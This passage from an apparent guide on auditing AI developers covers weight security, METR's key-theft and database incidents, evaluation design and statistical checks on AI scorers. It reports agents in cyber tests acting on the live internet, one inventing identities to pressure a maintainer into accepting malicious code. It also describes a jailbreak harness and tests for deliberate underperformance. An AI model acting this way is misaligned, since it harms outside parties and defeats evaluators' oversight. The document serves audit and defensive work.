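The hardware limit at SL4 slows theft. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits output to one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.

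RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level, so a developer's claim to meet SL2 gives no assurance about its own staff. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter post by multipliercg, reports that a task force has since worked on turning SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

RAND says its lists of measures are rough benchmarks, not a compliance regime. Opinions on the top levels ranged from SL3 measures stopping everyone to no system being able to seriously hinder the best state attackers. An assessor who has confirmed every SL3 measure should therefore not sign a statement that the developer would stop a criminal syndicate. It is safer to report separately which measures are in place and what happened when skilled people attacked the system. The lists also date from 2024, while each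 level is defined by what a class of attacker can do now. Criminals can now use AI agents to search for weaknesses, so a list that was sufficient for SL3 in 2024 may no longer be.

Stolen know-how can be as valuable as stolen weights and is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the security levels to training methods and similar knowledge, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. Its central recommendation is compartmentalisation, meaning that few people know a complete method. An embedded evaluator who interviews every team works against this and could learn more than most employees know. One remedy is to have different members of the audit team hear different parts. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality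 agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the developer cannot share directly.

### Relying on a specialist's report or testing again

An assessor without security training can rely on a specialist's report or have another specialist repeat the work. Repeating it costs money and adds some risk, since every new team that probes a developer's network learns where it is weak. Relying on the report makes sense if it is recent, covers the claim being assessed and comes from capable people whom the developer doesn't control. New tests are justified if the systems have changed a great deal, or if an error in that single report could lead to a severe failure. In intermediate cases, the assessor can rely on the specialist for the attack tests and redo a few inexpensive checks, such as the export of permissions. If the results differ from those in the report, the assessor has reason to trust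 the rest of it less.

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims in November 2026 that no disgruntled employee could copy the weights of Model M, and offers a SOC 2 Type II report as evidence.

| Question to ask | What the report contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: does it cover the systems in the claim? | The customer product and customer data | It is no evidence about the research cluster, which holds the weights |
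| Date: what has changed since? | January to June; the developer moved to a new cluster in August | A management letter stating that nothing important has changed is only the developer's word |
| Exclusions: what does it leave to others? | The cloud provider's data centres | The assessor needs the provider's own report |
| Exceptions: what failed? | 3 of 25 former employees kept their access for over a week | This bears directly on a claim about disgruntled staff |
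| Attacker: did anyone try to break in? | No | Nobody has shown that an insider would fail |
| Specialist: who did the work, and who chose them? | An accounting firm that the developer chose, with no experience of AI clusters | Good evidence on old accounts, weak evidence on weights |

The accountants might still have given a clean opinion, because they judge whether the controls meet the criteria overall. The assessor therefore has to read the list of exceptions as well as the opinion. With a sample of 25, the true share of former employees who kept their access could be between about 3% and 31%.

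This report does not support the claim. The assessor should ask for a new test on the research cluster, in which a specialist with an ordinary researcher's account tries to copy a dummy file as large as the weights off the cluster. If the developer refuses, the assessor can report on the customer product but not on the weights.

### METR's two incidents

The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. This is fair, since an assessor may hold keys to unreleased models or models without safeguards. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, which it regards as near misses. METR sorts what it holds into four categories.

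| Category | Data | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that are already public | None |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, to hidden reasoning, or to models without production safeguards |
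| Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None |

Information barriers protect sensitive model access and highly sensitive information. METR keeps published data and generic model access easy for its researchers to use, and the problem began there.

In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal rented cloud computer, which also held a METR key to public models. The machine had a login page, but a flaw in the AI-written software silently disabled the login. For several days anyone on the internet could get in, and an attacker took the key and used it for three weeks. The model developer had given METR free credits, but the stolen usage would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices.

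METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice. It often runs very large evaluations, and tests of unreleased models produce so many odd error messages that its staff had grown used to them. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. Because METR wasn't paying, it received no bill and had no budget to run out. It also could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

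An alarm set at a fixed sum would have only partly helped, because legitimate usage can also be large. METR and Redwood's six-day investigation at OpenAI later used about $400,000 of credits. A better check is to match each key's usage to a list of planned runs, much as an assessor traces sessions to a log. Usage that belongs to no run is suspicious even if it is small. METR finally caught the theft when it recognised that the extra usage was not part of any evaluation.

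METR then cut off the researcher's access, replaced every key on the machine, wiped the researcher's laptop and informed the AI company. Calif, its outside security consultant, validated the findings. METR found no compromise beyond the one key.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The hackers were using AI agents to look for weaknesses and trying to trick METR's staff. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

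Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public transcript viewer. Queries returned public data by default, but a bug also gave access to unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold nothing more sensitive than outputs from public models, but it also contained some outputs from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service down and paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or saw anything non-public. METR had switched the service off during the first shutdown, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

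Data categories protect only data that people file correctly. A rule that requires categories should also require the assessor to periodically search the less protected stores for material that belongs behind a barrier.

METR has since moved its public services to an environment separate from its internal systems. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application online, and METR has tightened its policy on keeping its keys or data on outside machines. It added fuller logs, keys that expire sooner, monitoring for unusual key usage and, where it could, spending alerts. It also hired a security lead, retired old systems and paid Calif for more attack tests, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

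METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which does not rule out incidents like these. A Type I report covers the design of controls on one date, and a researcher's personal cloud machine would probably fall outside the system it describes. A developer that asked METR only for the certificate would not have learned about either weakness. It would do better to ask for the history of incidents and what METR changed after each one. Developers should not disqualify an assessor merely for having had incidents, because that would favour organisations that do not look for intruders or do not disclose the ones they find.

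### Tests that reach real systems

Hurel and colleagues concentrate on deliberate attacks and accidents, which they distinguish from misbehaviour by the model itself. Such misbehaviour became a practical problem for assessors within months. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside organisations, AISI and Irregular. AISI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' capabilities and had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Irregular had intended to keep the models offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected, and a model attacked a real website that it appears to have mistaken for part of the exercise.

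AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs on seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

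These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within about an hour staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. Detection may have taken up to three days because AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also had not told the agents what they could and could not do online.

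AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It is also giving its cyber tests the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had, and will require a justification for internet access. In October, AISI followed up by describing its security changes and the remaining work. Isolation also has to keep information from reaching the model. In an AISI experiment from April, an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

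OpenAI announced in August that it would review its approach to outside testing. The review was to cover how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It was also to set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop a test, and notification after an incident. These are sensible topics for any audit rules. But a developer has a stake in how strict the requirements are, because a model tested without tools or internet access may look less capable than it is. The assessor should therefore be able to record any restriction that weakened the test.

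Isolation is also much easier to check before a test than afterwards. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before a run takes a few seconds. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems from misconfigured third-party environments. If each case was a single run, someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three.

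According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the discovery. AISI did not notify OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the alarm. It had many runs to review and may not have known at first that OpenAI's model was involved. A contract can allow for this by setting a short deadline for a first warning and a longer one for the full findings. The British government also plans to legislate on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Contracts should cover near misses too, because METR's exposed database might not have qualified for reporting otherwise.

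### Where to run the tests

The model, the test environment and the transcripts can each be kept in a different place. A developer will rarely hand over the model itself, since it could leak. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The practical choice is therefore where to keep the test environment and the transcripts.

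| | On site | Remote access to the developer's environment | The assessor's own environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of tests and records | The developer's premises and devices | The developer's servers | The assessor's servers, with the model answering over the internet |
| Security | Little data can leave, but people still carry know-how in their heads | No bulk data leaves if the developer blocks downloads; a stolen login is the main danger | Two organisations have keys and transcripts to defend |
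| Independence | The developer can watch the work and controls the equipment | The developer can see the tests and could train on them | The assessor controls tests and records, but still relies on the developer to supply the right model |
| Cost | Travel, escorts and staff time, in every audit | High for the developer at first, low for each later audit | Security staff, servers and monitoring, which the assessor must pay for |
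| Suits | Source code, interviews, incident records | Activations, fine-tuning, large internal datasets | Private test tasks, tests of the public product |

A single audit can use all three. An assessor might run its private test tasks from its own servers, study activations remotely and read incident records on site. Where records stay with the developer, the assessor can detect later tampering by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the file's contents and takes almost no computing or storage.

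Security requirements can also shrink the supply of assessors. At SL3, RAND expects a developer's suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. If rules applied this to every assessor, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff would have to match the security of one of the richest companies in the world. Basing the requirement on what each assessor holds is more reasonable. A small team can then work on very sensitive material that stays at the developer and keep less sensitive work on its own servers.

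### Minimum clauses

A workable rule set needs at least the following clauses. The numbers are examples.

1. The developer shall list every copy of the weights in scope, every system that holds evidence for the audit, and every account, human or automated, that can read or change them. The assessor shall compare the list with the actual permissions.
2. Nobody whose activity a log records may alter or delete its entries. The developer shall keep the logs for at least a year after the audit.
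3. Before relying on a specialist security report, the assessor shall record its scope, dates, exclusions and exceptions, who wrote it, and which attackers it considers. The assessor shall not use it as evidence about systems outside its scope.
4. A conclusion about a security level shall name the attackers concerned, and shall report the measures in place separately from the results of attack tests.
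5. Before access begins, the parties shall sort all material into categories and agree where the assessor may store each one. The assessor shall disclose its own security incidents from the past two years and what it changed afterwards.
6. Each key shall serve one project, carry a usage limit and expire when the project ends. The assessor shall match its usage to planned runs every day.
7. Before each run, the assessor shall confirm that the test environment can reach only approved addresses. Internet access requires a written reason, and the instructions to the model shall state what it may do online.
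8. A person or program with the power to stop the run shall watch it throughout. Contact with an unapproved system, or use of a credential from outside the test, shall stop it automatically.
9. Each party shall warn the other of a suspected incident or near miss within 24 hours and give a full account within 30 days. The party that ran the test shall warn affected outsiders as soon as it identifies them.
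10. On the last day, the developer shall cancel all access. The assessor shall delete or return sensitive data, except for the evidence it needs to support its conclusion, which the developer shall preserve if it is too sensitive to leave the premises.
11. A developer that restricts or suspends access on security grounds shall give its reasons in writing. The assessor may report the restriction and what it prevented.

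## Reviewing how an evaluation was designed and run

Much of the evidence an assessor examines will be test results. Audit rules should normally have the assessor review how a test was designed and run, rather than judge the model's outputs. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave dangerous help with a pathogen in only 3 of 500 attempts. The assessor would leave biologists to decide which of the 500 answers are dangerous, and would examine how the developer chose the requests, set up the model and organised the scoring.

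Few assessors could judge the outputs well. A recipe for growing a bacterium may succeed or fail because of one temperature, and a reader without laboratory training will tend to flag answers that sound alarming and miss a mundane correction that would fix a failing experiment. The answers may also be hazardous or confidential, so each additional reader adds to the security burden.

Rulings on single answers also lead to arguments. Two biologists may disagree about whether a tip is textbook knowledge, and the developer can contest each ruling against it by finding the same tip in a library book. The assessor could spend weeks on these disputes and still not know whether the 500 requests resembled anything a real attacker would ask.

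Someone qualified still has to score the answers, and the assessor has to decide how far to trust that person's work. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company's accounts depend on expertise they lack.

### How auditors rely on experts

Auditors may have to give an opinion on accounts that include estimates they can't make themselves, such as how much oil lies under a field. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019) is the British edition of ISA 620, the international standard on using an expert's work. Like the general assurance standard, it requires the auditor to judge the expert's competence and objectivity, and then the finished work. The auditor considers whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with other evidence, whether the main assumptions and methods make sense, and whether the source data are relevant, complete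 and accurate. If the work is inadequate, the auditor must agree on further work with the expert or carry out other procedures. The auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

All of this applies to AI. Competence includes past success in getting strong performance from similar models. The main assumption is usually that the test tasks resemble the real activity. The methods are the harness and the scoring, and the source data are the tasks and transcripts.

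In January 2026 the IAASB explicitly banned auditors from using an expert who lacks the necessary competence, or whose objectivity is threatened in ways that safeguards cannot reduce to an acceptable level. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), the standard had previously only implied this. Some respondents to the consultation wanted the standard to say clearly that safeguards can make a conflicted expert acceptable, particularly in countries with few experts. AI testing also has few experts. A specialist who once consulted for the developer might be acceptable if a second specialist checks the work. Someone who helped to design the test under review probably would not be, since the IAASB lists a significant role in preparing the audited information among its examples of threats that safeguards may not fix.

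The analogy is limited because ISA 620 covers only experts who work for the auditor. A different standard covers experts who help the company prepare its accounts, and a developer's own testing staff are in the same position as those experts. An assessor can ask the same questions about the staff's assumptions, methods and data, but cannot treat them as independent, so the assessor should have part of the test repeated or find other evidence.

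### Seven questions in order

The assessor should start with whether the test measures the claim at all, since a perfect record of an irrelevant test is useless.

| Question | Record to request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure the claim? | A definition of the ability, and the reason for including each type of task | The claim is about carrying out attacks, but the tasks are multiple-choice questions |
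| Is the harness suitable? | The prompts, tools and code around the model, and the kind of claim they were built for | The harness lacks a tool or memory feature that real users have |
| Was elicitation strong enough? | A log of every setup the testers tried, with the results | The testers tried one prompt, or counted refusals as inability |
| Did the testers justify the budget and stopping point? | Success rates at several budgets, and the reason for each limit | Success was still rising at the largest budget |
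| Were the tasks solvable and new to the model? | A working solution for each task, and where and when anyone published it | Nobody has ever solved some tasks, or the model recites details it has not yet seen |
| Did the testers fix the settings beforehand? | A dated test plan and its history of changes | Thresholds or exclusions appear after the first results |
| Can someone else repeat the run? | The exact model version, provider, code, settings and full logs | A repeat gives a clearly different score |

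An invented case shows how much each question can matter. A developer claims that Model M, working without human help, would break into fewer than 10% of small companies' networks. Its evidence is that the model broke into 4 of 100 simulated networks. This only just supports the claim, because at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 9.9%.

The developer benefits from a low score here, so the assessor should look hardest for anything that lowered the score. If the claim were that the model is good at something, such as finding flaws in a customer's code, the assessor should look hardest for anything that raised it.

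### Matching the test and harness to the claim

The simulated networks need to resemble those of real small companies. If they are much better defended, the model's failures are weak evidence of how it would do against an ordinary firm. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators write down precisely what they intend to measure. It says they should then record whether a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures it directly, is merely related to it, or predicts some real outcome. An assessor who knows nothing about networks can check that this record exists, then ask an outside security specialist to examine ten of the simulated networks and explain how they differ from a typical small company's.

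The right harness depends on the kind of claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds:

- **What a model can do.** The tester should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together.
- **How two models compare.** Both models should face the same tasks, scoring and budget, in one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance.
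- **How well safeguards hold.** The tester should use the strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

The claim about Model M is of the first kind, so a bare harness that is adequate for ranking models could give a misleadingly low score. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information during a long task. Without compaction, a model may lose passwords it found hours earlier, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it cannot complete the attack.

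Safeguard tests can go wrong in the same way. AISI's experts found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method to each request automatically. A test with prompts typed in one at a time would have supported only a narrower claim about casual misuse. An excessive budget can also make the risk look greater than it is, so the attack has to match what the attackers named in the claim could do.

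For comparisons, consistency matters more. METR estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. When it added tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup. An assessor who finds scores from before and after such a change on the same chart should ask whether anyone reported the change and retested the models.

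OpenAI does not try to settle how to test for misalignment or for what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The International Network also leaves out tests of tendencies, so both documents are of limited use for Apollo's four claims about subversion.

### Effort and budget

Testers elicit a model's abilities by trial and error, rewording instructions, adding tools and adjusting how long the model reasons. A log of these attempts lets the assessor see how hard they tried. If the log for Model M shows a single prompt and one afternoon's work, the 4% result may reflect the testers' limited effort more than the model's ability.

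Refusals need to be counted separately from failures. Suppose Model M declined to attempt 30 of the 100 networks and succeeded on 4 of the 70 it tried. Its success rate is then 5.7%, and the true rate could be as high as 14%, so the test no longer supports the claim. The assessor has to count the refusals and ask for a rerun with the helpful-only version, but doesn't have to decide whether any refusal was appropriate.

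A model might also fail an evaluation on purpose. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it know that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. The result suggests that the model did not fail this test on purpose, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a situation it believed was real.

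The token budget can change a result just as much. When AISI raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends presenting such a score as a lower bound, because the maximum is unknown. For Model M, the assessor should ask for success rates at several budgets. If the rates are 1%, 2% and 4% as the budget doubles, the developer has no basis for assuming that the rate would stay under 10% after the next doubling.

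Testers should decide when to stop based on what the attackers in the claim could afford. OpenAI also suggests considering the expected cost of each success. If one attempt on a network costs $200 in computing and 4% of attempts succeed, each break-in costs $5,000 on average, which a criminal gang could find worthwhile despite the low success rate. The assessor should also check who decided how many networks to test. A team that tests 20 at a time and stops when the overall success rate looks low enough will report rates that are too low.

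### Tasks, settings and repeat runs

Test tasks are often broken. A file may be missing, a service may be unreliable, or the instructions may leave out a detail that the correct answer depends on. If 20 of the 100 simulated networks were impossible to enter, Model M succeeded on 4 of the remaining 80, and its true success rate could be above 12%. The assessor can find such faults without hacking skills by asking for a record of a person or program completing each task in the same environment.

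Contamination usually has the opposite effect. If the solutions were in the model's training data, or it could look them up during the test, the score will overstate its ability. That would make the result for Model M conservative but undermine a claim about the model's skill. Besides using private tasks like SecureBio's, evaluators can check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, as OpenAI recommends.

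Testers can search for the setup that elicits the strongest performance and still report results from fixed settings if they use different tasks for each. The International Network's guidance splits the tasks into three sets. Testers explore freely on two to five tasks, adjust their setup on another 70–80%, and then freeze it and run the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. According to the guidance, adjusting a setup on the same tasks that produce the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes.

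The split can leave too few tasks for a precise score. With 100 networks, only about 25 would count towards Model M's score, and one success in 25 is compatible with a true rate as high as 20%. The developer would need about 400 networks to support its claim as strongly as it could without the split. The percentages are a starting point, but the number of tasks in each set matters more. The developer could adjust its setup on 50 new networks and keep all 100 for the final run. In either case, it should pre-register the threshold, the exclusions and the number of attempts for that run.

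Repeating the run is the most direct check. A model's answers vary for technical reasons even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the assessor should not expect identical results. If Model M's true success rate is 4%, it would succeed on four or more of 20 randomly chosen networks less than 1% of the time, so an assessor who sees that result should investigate. The cause may be innocent, since companies that host the same model can run it with different memory limits or in a compressed form. The record therefore has to name the provider as well as the model.

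### STREAM, Evaluation Cards and the other guides

Assessors can use existing guides for much of this, but the guides serve different purposes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. Its checklist, developed with 23 experts, covers the threat, the tasks and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. For example, a developer should say which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, whether it fixed those criteria in advance, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer should give it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

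This helps an assessor find gaps quickly, but McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that the standard covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could meet every item with an honest description of a poor test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that combines published scores with information about the models and benchmarks behind them. It flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, distinguishes developers' results from outsiders', and shows where scores are not comparable. It also traces each headline score to a specific part of a benchmark. For example, one score of 0.994 on "MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version.

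The analysis covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. A developer may well hold the missing settings internally, so an auditor has reason to request them before recording a finding against the test.

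| Guide | Best use in an audit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | Choosing a harness and budget for tests of agents and safeguards | Tests for misalignment |
| The International Network's guidance | Checking how someone ran an existing, automatically scored benchmark | Safeguards, most issues specific to agents, building new tests and interpreting results |
| McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM | Finding gaps in a developer's report on chemical and biological benchmarks | Whether the test was any good |
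| Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards | Comparing published scores and tracing them to their settings | Anything missing from the public record |

The assessor still has to decide whether the test fits the developer's claim. A benchmark can be fully documented and run without errors but have little to do with that claim.

### METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In 2025 OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone could download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how, because criminals could retrain the model, OpenAI first retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

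OpenAI asked METR and others to review the method while there was still time to change it. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, another model given the same kind of retraining. Its reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out building a large new test. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

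METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a model's classification as "High" might depend on it. METR asked for extra checks on the test and for training data more like it. It made these requests without judging individual answers about biology. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores on an earlier version of the test and reran all the models. It also added training examples in which o3 had planted errors in biology procedures.

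OpenAI made other changes only in part. For example, METR had asked to see how performance rose with more computing during biology and cyber tests, but OpenAI published this for only one test. According to METR, OpenAI's model card lists nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for "High", which METR considers only partly addressed.

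OpenAI's answer to that request left the largest gap. It first replied that it decides through a holistic process, then that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not show METR the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore assess how well the experiments measured the model's ability, but not whether the score was low enough to justify the classification. METR also judged the urgent changes by reading the published paper, which is weaker evidence than repeating the tests. An audit rule for this kind of review should require the developer to give the reviewer the threshold and its date before the results are in, even if the public never sees them.

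### METR's review of an Anthropic staff survey

Reviewers may have to assess evidence other than model tests, such as staff surveys. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Most of its tests had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

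In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's employee survey as an assessor would examine a benchmark. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even unanimous agreement would have been compatible with a 40% chance, which is not very low. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that the survey was a main input for ruling the danger level in or out, and it put the key question under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with only those five, which could only have moved the result toward "Unlikely".

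Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also found gaps in the argument Anthropic built on the survey. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, and Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

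METR recommended surveying more participants, using neutral wording, and either offering "below 1%" as an answer or letting participants give any percentage. It also suggested tracking other signs of progress, such as research spending. METR shared its list of disagreements with Anthropic on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published two versions of the review in May. The second omits two issues that METR expected Anthropic to correct: the miscounted employee and the missing word "modest" in the description of the improvements. Neither correction would make the survey stronger evidence. METR (2026) recommends the first version to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic originally published it.

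METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not rule out that the five employees were pressured, though it had no reason to suspect this. It also did not look deeply into whether AI research is an early warning for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons. That would have been a natural point to bring in another expert.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field after months of public use. METR gives each major claim separate grades for whether the developer explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. Audit rules should require the same separation, because with a single grade METR would have had to either endorse Anthropic's weak survey or suggest that the model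 was dangerous.

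## Checking scores and transcripts by sampling

An assessor who relies on experts to judge individual answers still has to find out how often the scores are wrong. In large tests the scorer is usually another AI model, because people don't have time to read thousands of transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check such scorers against human judgments on a representative sample. An assessor can run this check without understanding the answers. They draw the sample, hide the scorer's labels, send the transcripts to experts to label, and compare the experts' labels with the scorer's.

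### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts to get dangerous laboratory help out of a model. An AI scorer flags 60 of the answers, and the developer reports a rate of 6%. That figure is not corrected for the scorer's mistakes, which include both missed dangerous answers and false alarms. The scorer's sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged.

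Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that two epidemiologists, Rogan and Gladen, published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 when checked against the experts' labels, the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 5.1%. That means about 51 of the 1,000 answers were dangerous, and the scorer caught 41 of them and raised 19 false alarms. With a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate drops to about 1.3%, because about 49 of the 60 flags are false alarms. If the developer had claimed a rate below 3%, the estimate would support the claim at a specificity of 0.95 but not at 0.98.

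Specificity matters this much because harmless answers far outnumber dangerous ones. Its importance also means the developer benefits if the scorer looks prone to false alarms, and the developer could make it look that way by testing it on harmless answers that sound alarming. The assessor should therefore draw the sample used to measure specificity.

The sample also has to be large. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the experts' sample and the test. If the experts had labelled 50 dangerous answers and 400 harmless ones, the interval around 5.1% would run from about 2.5% to 8%. With only 100 harmless answers, it would run from zero to almost 9%.

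Lee and colleagues assume that the scorer's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can also depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler measures a scorer by its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, this number was 0.38 when Mistral Large scored answers by Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 when it scored answers by Gemma 3. Because the formula divides by this number, small calibration errors grow very large when it is low. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

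A rule should therefore require fresh labels whenever the developer changes the model under test. A new scoring model also needs fresh labels, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, METR and several other bodies.

### Blind double-marking

The correction assumes the experts' labels are correct, but experts disagree. In double-marking, two experts label the same transcripts separately, and a third person or an agreed procedure settles the differences. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the scorer's verdicts and the researchers' expected result from the experts, since either could sway their labels.

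The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement when the behaviour is rare. Suppose each of two experts flags 5 transcripts out of 100, and they never flag the same one. They agree on 90% of the transcripts, yet they have not agreed on a single dangerous answer. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

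Chance agreement here is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. But kappa can also be low when markers mostly agree on a rare label. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports three other measures for this reason. An assessor can avoid much of this problem by asking for four raw counts: items flagged by both markers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

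Human annotators may agree with each other no better than they agree with an AI scorer. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two annotators labelled 100 responses that a panel of AI scorers had also judged. On the distinction that mattered most to the study, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.68, while their kappas with the panel were 0.71 and 0.81. The panel did well, but the human labels it was compared with were uncertain. The assessor should report the experts' disagreement alongside the corrected rate, because the confidence interval does not account for it.

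A total can also be right when individual labels are wrong. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested whether coding agents warned their users about malicious material. An AI scorer and the human markers both counted 20 warnings in 192 transcripts, but the scorer had missed three real warnings and counted three false ones. Such errors cancel out in a claim about a rate, but every label matters when one confirmed case would refute the claim, as with Apollo's claim that no model attempted subversion.

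### Planted items

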